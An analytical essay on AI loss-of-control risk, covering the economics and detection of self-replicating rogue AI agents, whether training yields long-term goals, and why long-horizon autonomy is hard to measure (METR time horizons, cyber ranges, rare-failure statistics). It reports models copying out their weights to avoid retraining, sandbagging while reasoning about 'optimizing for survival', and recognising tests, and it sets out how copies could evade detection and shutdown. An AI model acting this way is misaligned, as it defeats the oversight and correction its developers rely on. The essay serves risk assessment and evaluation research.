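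1. A capable model gets outside its developer's control, because the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them or the model copies them out.
2. Its copies can obtain computing power and the money to keep paying for it.
3. On average, each copy starts more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down.
4. People can't or don't raise the rate of shutdowns enough to reverse the growth.
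5. The population does severe harm.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the growth premise. Suppose a copy earns $30 a day and costs $24 a day to run, and a new copy costs $60 to start. Each copy then has $6 a day to spare, so ten copies can together pay for one more every day. The population therefore grows by 10% a day and doubles in about seven days. At that rate, a hundred copies would become 100,000 in 73 days.

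If hosting companies and police remove 10% of the copies each day, a copy lasts ten days on average and saves $60 in that time, exactly the price of one replacement. New copies then only replace the lost ones, and growth stops. The population grows only if the average copy saves more than a replacement costs.

| Change to the invented example | Daily change in copies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10% | Doubles in about 7 days |
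| Earnings fall from $30 to $27 | +5% | Doubles in about 14 days |
| People remove 10% a day | 0 | Stays the same size |
| People remove 15% a day | −5% | Halves in about 14 days |
| Running costs rise from $24 to $48 | No growth | Each copy loses $18 a day and can't pay its rent |
| Copies run on hacked servers and pay no rent | +50% | Doubles in under 2 days |

The example depends heavily on a thin profit margin. Its price of $24 a day is the bottom of the range that Air and colleagues give for a single data-centre chip. At the top of that range, $48 a day, the business fails. Their larger model would cost at least $120 a day. An agent that earned much more than $30 a day could afford these higher prices, and one server can run several agents at once. But earnings would probably fall as the copies competed for the same freelance jobs or tried to defraud the same people, so growth could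 not continue at a constant rate.

The example also shows that the authorities would not have to find every copy at once. Air and colleagues are right that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, and that survivors could start again if people stopped looking for them. But if people keep removing copies at a high enough rate, the population shrinks even if most copies escape on any given day. At 15% a day, 100,000 copies would fall to about one copy after seven and a half months.

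A large population of self-copying AI systems would not in itself be a severe harm. If each copy stole $30 a day, about 18 million copies would need a year to steal $200 billion. Victims often lose more than a thief gains, so fewer copies could cause that much loss, but the number would still be enormous. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, acknowledges that some self-copying systems could spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. It focuses on a model that is catastrophically dangerous for other reasons and can also copy itself. Replication would make such a model very hard to withdraw.

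Two further arguments address this gap. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a powerful rogue AI could threaten a state and might be impossible to deter, since it would lack the motives that threats usually work on. This is plausible, but it assumes that the AI is powerful, which is what needs to be shown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that replication could produce systems optimised for survival and spread, as natural selection does. For that to happen, the copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Copies with identical weights could still differ in their instructions and notes, and their weights could diverge if they retrained themselves.

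### Computing power and detection

An escaped model needs suitable chips to run on. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have them, and they think finding ones an agent can break into is probably the main bottleneck. An agent could rent servers instead, but it would face identity checks, which models could not reliably pass as of February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The most capable models may also need specialised equipment that few sellers offer.

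Others reply that these obstacles are shrinking. Smaller public models keep improving, and an escaped agent could switch to one of them or train a cheaper imitation of itself. Air and colleagues tested whether an agent could hack a server and install a working copy of a model there, and it succeeded with models small enough to run on the best consumer graphics cards. *The Closing Window* judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that no authority monitors. Neither of these last two points explains how the model would pay for computing power.

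Copying a model leaves traces that a company could detect. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual chip use, new software for running models, and network scanning. But AI companies routinely move large models between servers, and the agents in the tests used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so no single signature identified them. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which the researchers compare with a median of ten days for a company to notice an intruder.

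In the invented example, a copy that rents its server has to run for ten days to earn enough to pay for a replacement. A copy on a hacked server would save enough in two days, so people would have to remove half of all copies every day to stop the growth. However, such copies would be using a cyber capability, which puts them outside OpenAI's definition of ARA.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how investigators might use public information to detect an AI outside human control, says that existing methods are built on the assumption that attackers have human motives, speed and limits. A tireless agent might evade these methods. Its tirelessness might also make it easier to spot, since hardly any human works through the night for a month on several hundred accounts.

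Prevention is simpler while the agent is still under someone's control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations cap an agent's resources, total spending and number of copies. In the example, a total spending cap below $60 would prevent the agent from starting a second copy. The caps don't protect against a criminal who wants the agent to spread.

### Why would a model want this?

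People might deliberately release AI agents to operate without human oversight. Air and colleagues expect that criminals and state-aligned groups will have reasons to release self-copying agents, for instance to gather intelligence, evade sanctions or keep access to networks whose owners are trying to remove them. Bengio and colleagues mention two less familiar motives. Some people may believe that humans should have less control over AI, and others may become attached to an AI system and want to free it. Bengio and colleagues are unsure how common these motives are, or whether people who have them could successfully direct a future system.

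An agent that someone releases deliberately can also end up with nobody directing it. In one experiment by Air and colleagues, each agent passed the original instructions to the next copy, with no person involved after the start. If a criminal released such an agent and then went to prison, the copies would still have their instructions. The model therefore needs no lasting aims of its own, because a text file that travels with it can provide a persistent aim.

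There is only weak evidence that models would try to replicate themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as models' measured ability to self-replicate rose steeply. They also cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This shows that models can behave this way when the situation gives them a strong reason, but it is far from showing that they have a general tendency to replicate.

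According to one theoretical argument, agents will start wanting to avoid shutdown as developers train them on longer tasks. An agent can achieve almost any long-term goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so having such a goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. The dispute is over whether training would produce long-term goals at all.

### Do long training tasks create long-term aims?

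Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argued in June 2026 that we should not expect models to develop long-term scheming by default. Speaking for himself in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that developers might easily train models to be deceptive by accident. But reinforcement learning rewards a model for its score on practice tasks, which Shah expects to last "a week or a month at most". A model should then learn to do whatever gets a high score in that time. Taking over the world is a poor way to do that, and would be worthwhile only for a model with much longer-term aims. Shah accepts that short-term deception might generalise into long-term scheming, and he considers this plausible enough to work on, but not the most likely outcome.

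*Fitness-Seekers*, from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a reason to agree. A "fitness-seeker" wants whatever training selects for, such as reward. A schemer wants something else in the long run and seeks reward only as a means to it, so it also has to keep checking whether seeking reward is still the best strategy. If the answer is always yes during training, that extra reasoning never changes what the schemer does and may disappear.

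Critics have questioned whether practice tasks will stay so short. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that its models' actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". But this describes how long the models work rather than the length of the tasks OpenAI trains them on, and a few weeks would still be within Shah's limit.

The length of an agent's task can differ from how far ahead its goals reach. Customers will want an agent that makes a business profitable over a year, but a developer can reward this without waiting a year, by grading a plan today on how well it seems likely to work. The model might learn to care about the grade, as Shah would predict, or about the year's profit, and it would behave much the same in training either way.

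Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses whether AIs that start with short-term aims would keep them. A copy might pick up an ambitious aim by chance, from an unusually ambitious assignment, or because seeking reward makes little sense once training is over. It could then pass the aim to other copies through shared memory or continued training. If so, the aim might need to arise only once among a very large number of copies. Shah's argument is about the typical model, so it doesn't rule this out. But the ambitious copy would have to persuade the others before any monitor noticed, and nobody has shown how likely that is.

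*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) assumes that a model learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards. It proves mathematically that the model is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it has the choice. The proof's relevance depends on its assumptions, and critics of this account of AI risk doubt the main one, which is that a trained model has a goal of this kind.

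Shah's argument seems strongest against the idea that a model will plan a takeover simply because developers trained it on week-long tasks. It is much less reassuring about a model that takes computing power so that it can pass this week's test, the motive 80,000 Hours described for rogue deployments. It also doesn't address agents instructed to keep spreading. Shah is also optimistic because he thinks many of the underlying problems will show up early enough for researchers to work on them. He admits, though, that a model that knew it was too weak to succeed might behave well until it was strong enough.

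### How far experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues, who wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, found no consensus on loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others find catastrophic outcomes implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

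The disagreement is about three conditions that Bengio and colleagues think would all have to hold. A system must be capable of undermining control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the model can reach and what it has permission to do. Someone could therefore agree with Shah about motives and still worry about a model with access to a cloud provider's controls. Someone else could expect models to be misaligned but trust companies to contain them.

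In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible", because agents reliably failed on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. That judgement was already dated seven months later, when OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a browser after working on it for 29 hours. But the result bears on only part of what they meant by autonomous operation, because Astra did not have to earn money, hide or survive attempts to remove it.

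Bengio and colleagues also list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence, much as OpenAI did when it made long-range autonomy a Research Category. They warn that even if experts agreed on which level of each ability was dangerous, the abilities might interact in ways nobody yet understands, which would make it difficult to tell when a model had become dangerous.

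## Why is it not yet well measured?

Even with better threat models, someone would still have to test for the abilities they describe. The most direct test of long-range autonomy would be to give an agent a harmful goal and a real target, leave it alone for a month, and measure the damage. Nobody can run that test, so developers rely on proxy evaluations. They test something easier to measure, such as a day's programming or an attack on an emulated network, and infer the agent's long-range autonomy from the results.

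### Long tasks need long tests

Testers can't create a long task by combining short ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, which METR would count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A tester could split that work among 1,000 agents. In a long task such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The steps therefore have to happen in order, so extra computers don't shorten the task.

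Testing a model takes a while even when the tasks are fairly short. METR runs each task six times independently, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. In theory this takes about a day, but in practice it takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. If each run lasted a month, a fault found in the third week would waste three weeks.

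Most of the tasks used to measure AI autonomy have been much shorter than the long-range activity this risk involves. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind METR's original results took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that should take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228. By May, it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

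METR reports its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To calculate it, METR needs to know how long people take, which is expensive to measure for long tasks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, having three people attempt one month-long task would cost about $50,000, and covering 30 such tasks would cost $1.5 million. Some of those people would give up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR plays down its data on human reliability because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks.

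In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had only estimated how long most of its longer tasks would take humans, without having anyone attempt them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, models' time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed in any version of the analysis. This is reassuring for forecasters, but less so for a company with a safety threshold, which needs to know the level a model has reached.

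METR also points out that most projects that take people months require collaboration, whereas its tasks are self-contained and involve no exchanges with a person. It therefore could not say whether a model with a three-year horizon could work alone for three years or would need the usual feedback from a manager. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy depends on that difference.

METR's November update to its tests added more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than the originals, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But in METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

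### A safe test has no real opponents

A cyber range is an emulated computer network in which an agent can attempt a whole attack without hurting anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company's range was too easy in two ways. It did not yet have the defences and monitoring of a hardened target, which could disrupt an attack in progress. It also had less clutter than a network that people have used for years, so the best route of attack was easier to find.

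OpenAI has started adding defences to its tests. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, failed a new scenario that temporarily locked out agents that set off too many alarms. But automatic alarms are still much easier to beat than people who adapt to what the agent does. Testing against human defenders would mean paying them for every hour of every run. They would also know that an attack was coming, which defenders of a real network usually don't.

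Social engineering is even harder to test. A realistic test would have to deceive people who had not agreed to take part, because people who had agreed would be on their guard. Researchers could have another model play the victim, but they would need to know how much easier or harder it was to deceive than a person.

Failure also has no consequences for an agent in most tests. OpenAI counted a cyber range scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. This is a form of pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model with only a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 93% of the time. The first few failures on a real network might alert the owner, so a pass is good evidence that the model can find a way through but weak evidence that it could carry out a real attack. OpenAI used the success rate on a single attempt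 for another test, which involves finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, because it wanted to measure consistency.

Bugs in test environments can change the results. In two scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets that OpenAI had exposed by mistake and used them instead of the intended solution. OpenAI called this realistic, which is fair, since real networks contain many such mistakes. But after OpenAI repaired the scenarios, the model solved one as intended and failed the other, so the testers' oversight had changed one of the two results.

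A test can also be harder than real life. One scenario relied on a 2025 vulnerability that OpenAI meant the model to look up, but OpenAI ran the scenario without web access. GPT-5.3-Codex found the vulnerability anyway. A less capable model might have failed the test but succeeded in the real world, where it could have searched the web.

### Tidy tasks and undirected work

A test is valid for long-range autonomy if models that score higher on it are also better at long, undirected operations. METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and a definition of success that a program can check. An agent working alone for a month would have to decide for itself what to attempt next, when a goal had become pointless, and whether its work was good enough.

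METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's original paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, including the automatic scoring.

Training probably makes the gap wider. If a program can grade a task, developers can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of practice at the work that is easiest to test. METR argues that testers who want to avoid overestimating real-world performance essentially have to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard. The November update included a task that a program can't easily grade, in which models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America reports that METR's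 staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

Abilities also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. An operation that needs both skills can fail because of the model's weaker one, and an average score would not show this.

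The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that between about two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Any estimate for month-long tasks has to assume how difficulty increases with time, and there is very little data on tasks that long to check the assumption.

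Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a separate index of model capability, but even a much smaller gap would matter for a safety threshold.

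Tidy test tasks may represent some kinds of crime better than they represent office work. An employee has to deal with whatever mess the job involves, whereas a criminal with a thousand possible victims can pick the ones whose systems suit an AI agent. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that models are safer than their scores suggest.

### A failure may be the tester's fault

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI tries to match what a determined adversary could achieve by using the model's highest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses. It should also try further training if it plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may build a better scaffold the following month. The UK AI Security Institute also considers scaffolding a key factor in advancing capabilities, according to *UK AI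 Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade body techUK.

Refusals can easily make a test underestimate a model. In one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a deliberately safe partial answer to 30% of the questions, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such responses as correct. This is sensible for a list of questions but works less well for long tasks. If an agent refuses at step 40 of 1,000, the tester learns almost nothing about the remaining 960 steps and can't reasonably assume that they would all have gone well.

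The scaffold can also affect which model appears stronger. In simulated network attacks run by Irregular, an AI security company, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time using OpenAI's Codex software, while the older GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded 100% of the time in Irregular's own scaffold. The comparison doesn't show whether the older model was better at these exercises or Irregular's scaffold suited them better.

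GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and Irregular then restarted it so that it would continue. This is a fair way to test what a criminal could do with the model, since a criminal could write a script to do the same. But the restarts obscure how far the model can act on its own initiative, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask for help is not yet working without direction.

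Good elicitation takes trial and error, which is slow on long tasks. A tester can try ten scaffolds one after another on a one-hour task in a day or two. On a one-week task, the same work would take ten weeks, and the developer might well have a newer model by then. Running the trials in parallel would be faster, but the tester couldn't learn from each trial before starting the next.

### Models that recognise a test

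Sandbagging could make even a well-run test misleading. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that it had become more common over the previous year for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A low score therefore doesn't always reflect a model's ability. But these were short questions, so the result doesn't show that a model could feign incompetence throughout a week's work.

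A model that recognises a test could mislead people by doing badly to hide an ability, or by behaving well to hide a bad tendency. Longer tests may be less convincing to the model. A simulated company, for example, has to stay consistent for a week across thousands of files and messages, and the model might realise from any mistake that the company isn't real. But the model would also have to keep up its own pretence for the whole week.

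OpenAI proposes handling sandbagging either by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using a conservative upper bound on the model's true capability. For long tasks, the upper bound has the same weakness as the rule for refusals, because nobody knows what a cautious estimate of the missing steps would be.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Capability and propensity need different tests, as Apollo's work on GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates. To measure capability, Apollo explicitly told the model to sabotage another model and took the best of ten attempts at each task. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and beat expert human practitioners. To measure propensity, Apollo tested how often the model concealed important information from users or developers, and found that the rate was low but not zero.

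The same runs can't easily measure both what a model can do and what it tends to do. OpenAI's special model versions that rarely refuse are useful for measuring capability, but they could badly misrepresent how the public model tends to behave.

Rare misbehaviour is especially hard to measure. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, independently each time, the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n* when *p* is small. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be about 3%, because a model that misbehaved that often would complete 100 runs without an incident about one time in 20.

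| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Agent-hours if each run lasts 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 4,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 120,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 million |

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. OpenAI found that Astra never attacked the infrastructure around its hacking exercises, but how reassuring this is also depends on the number of runs.

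One agent would need almost 14 years to work for 120,000 hours, but 1,000 agents could do it in five days. A large AI company could probably afford that. It would be much harder to create enough different situations, which are needed because 3,000 runs of the same task could all miss the one circumstance in which the model misbehaves. METR faces a similar problem in measuring reliability. It estimates that measuring a time horizon at a 99% success rate would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

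Someone also has to check that the runs recorded as clean contained no failures. At one hour per run, reviewing 3,000 of them would take one person about 18 months of full-time work. If reviewers noticed only half of all failures, finding none would show only that the true rate was below about 1 in 500. Automated reviewers would be faster, but the developer would need to measure how often they missed failures, which requires a set of known failures to test them on.

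Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be too high for a popular product. If customers started a million long runs a week, about a thousand would fail. Most of these failures would presumably be trivial, but a developer worried about severe harm is interested in a tiny fraction of them, which is too small to measure directly with any practical number of ordinary test runs.

### What a low score can rule out

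Developers can reply that an unrealistic proxy can still be useful. An agent that can't cross an undefended network won't cross a defended one, so failing an easy test can rule out a danger, even though passing it wouldn't establish that the danger exists.

OpenAI used this reasoning in cybersecurity. It studied past incidents involving severe harm and found that each had required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each of these skills and treated strong results on all three as necessary, but not sufficient, for High capability. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, fell below High because it was not consistent enough.

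This argument is good when models are weak, and it applies to long-range autonomy too. If an agent usually breaks down within an hour, testers have little need to find out whether it could run a criminal campaign for a month. But the argument rests on the assumptions that the skill is necessary, that the testers drew out the model's best performance, and that the model was trying. Better scaffolds undermine the second assumption, and sandbagging undermines the third.

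When a model scores high, its developer also can't use the tests to rule out a dangerous capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. The same model solved none of the challenges in another Irregular benchmark, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage operations and recover from unexpected events. This benchmark seems closer to long-range autonomy than the tests the model passed. But OpenAI didn't treat success on it as necessary for High capability, so it couldn't use the failure to rule that capability out.

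Small differences matter more as models approach a threshold. On the web application test that OpenAI used to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. If the threshold lay between those scores, chance could easily have put the two models on different sides of it. OpenAI also considered other evidence, including the cyber range, where the share of scenarios passed rose from 53% to 80%.

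Once low scores can no longer rule out a danger, a developer loses the simplest safety argument, which is that the model isn't capable of doing the harm. Apollo noted that the improvement it saw in sabotage might already reduce confidence in such arguments. The developer could argue instead that the model wouldn't choose to do harm, but that claim about propensity could take thousands of long runs to support. The developer could also argue that oversight would stop the model in time, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

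## What do task time horizons tell us?

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how well AI agents handle long tasks. Much of their appeal comes from using human working time as the unit, because most people can understand a job that takes a skilled programmer two hours more easily than a benchmark score of 63%. According to Fithian, METR's chart of horizons against release dates also helped build political support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

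### From a set of tasks to one number

METR begins with a set of tasks, such as writing a particular function or building a model that sorts data into categories. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks the result. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and each task typically gets about four attempts. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.) In the suite that METR used in the first half of 2026, 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's figure instead, as Fithian reports.

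AI agents then attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and no human help. METR records each run as a success or a failure. For each agent, it fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *p* is the agent's chance of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *α* reflects the agent's general ability, and the slope *β* is how quickly the odds worsen as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) = *α*/*β* and the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

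Suppose an agent has an *α* of 5.4 and a *β* of 0.6, with time in minutes. Its horizon is 2⁹ minutes, or about eight and a half hours. Each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by about 1.8, so it has a 35% chance on a 17-hour task and a 65% chance on one that takes just over four hours. A slope of 0.6 is realistic, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports roughly that average for the original task suite.

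METR also publishes 80% horizons, which it calculates from the same curve. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The agent in the example would therefore succeed at least four times in five only on tasks of an hour and three quarters or less.

### From an hour to a work week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the method and applied it to models going back to 2019. The 170 tasks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and included 66 short ones written for the study. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months, though the pace might have picked up since 2024. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and improvements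 in reasoning and tool use. They calculated that if the trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years automate many tasks that take people a month.

Growth since then has been much faster than one doubling every seven months. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's podcast interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. METR soon estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

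The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. It is easy to estimate where a curve crosses 50% when there are plenty of tasks that the agent usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 failed so few tasks in the suite that it is hard to tell where its curve falls to 50%, so the upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower one. Cotra adds that the human times for many of the longest tasks are guesses, which makes the estimates even noisier.

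METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but in a February progress report it was already calling for much longer tasks. It issued the warning about horizons above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

In November METR published results from a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent with the earlier results. The best horizon rose from 59 minutes to 40 hours, a little over five doublings, in about a year and a half. At one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about six hours.

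The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between, and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. The growth rate is probably more reliable than any single time horizon, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

Nobody can tell from the chart how long the growth will last. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at some date. METR did not try fitting a curve that eventually levels off, because the results showed no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

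### What a ten-hour horizon means

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can run. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things. An agent might therefore finish a ten-hour task in two hours, but it might also run for a week on a task it will never solve.

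For the same reason, the 29 hours that Astra spent breaking into a browser are not a time horizon. Converting them into one would require knowing how long skilled people would have taken to find the same attack. That could be far more than 29 hours, especially as Astra had other agents to help it.

The people whose work METR times are also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says an expert in an ordinary job would probably need less time. An experienced employee who already knows the code might do a "ten-hour" task in an afternoon. This matters a lot for forecasts of which jobs AI will automate, but less for cyberattacks, since an intruder who has just broken into a network doesn't know much about it either.

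The "50%" in a 50% time horizon is easy to misread. METR says that an agent with a ten-hour horizon falls somewhere between completing half of all ten-hour tasks every time and completing every ten-hour task half of the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

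### A half-life for success

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model than METR's curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Imagine that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the human's working time. How far the agent has already got makes no difference. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If the agent gets through the first ten hours half of the time, it gets through the next ten half of those times, and so completes a 20-hour task a quarter of the time. In general, for a task of length *t* and an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*:

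chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with *h* as the half-life. The formula is also the *pⁿ* rule for a chain of steps, with minutes in place of steps. Its only parameter is *h*, the agent's 50% horizon. The horizon for another success rate *q* is *h* multiplied by log₂(1/*q*).

An agent with a 10-hour horizon would then have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. A 40-hour task is four half-lives long, so the agent would complete it one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. METR's logistic curve gives different answers for the same agent:

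| For an agent with a 10-hour horizon | Half-life model | Logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task it completes 99% of the time | About 9 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Longest task it completes 80% of the time | 3.2 hours | 2 hours |
| Chance of completing a 40-hour task | 6% | 23% |
| Chance of completing a 167-hour task (a month's work) | About 1 in 100,000 | 8% |

The two models' estimates differ by a factor of two or three on the shorter tasks, but by more than 8,000 on the month-long task. An agent with an 8% chance of running a month-long criminal operation would be a serious danger and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance mostly wouldn't be, but METR's published horizon would be ten hours for both.

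### How well the half-life model fits

The half-life model accurately predicts the relation between the 50% and 80% horizons for at least one agent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, reports METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as of March 2026, which were about 55 minutes for the 50% horizon and 20 minutes for the 80% horizon. From the 55-minute figure, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes, while a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts 11 minutes. METR's method can match both reported figures, but it does so by fitting a second number, the slope, separately for each agent.

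The time-horizon model predicts results on individual tasks poorly. For an agent with GPT-5's horizon, it predicts a success rate of 40% to 63% on every task that takes people 90 minutes to three hours. METR usually runs each task six times. If the prediction were right, all six runs would have the same result on at most about 7% of those tasks. But GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of them. Tasks of similar length evidently differ greatly in how well they suit an agent.

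These differences affect any extrapolation to longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 60 hours on half of all tasks and three hours on the other half. It would complete about 50% of 10-hour tasks, the same as an agent with a single half-life of ten hours. But it would complete about 31% of 40-hour tasks, while the single half-life model predicts 6%. Nearly all of those successes would be on tasks with the 60-hour half-life. If real agents are like this one, the single half-life model underestimates how well they do on very long tasks.

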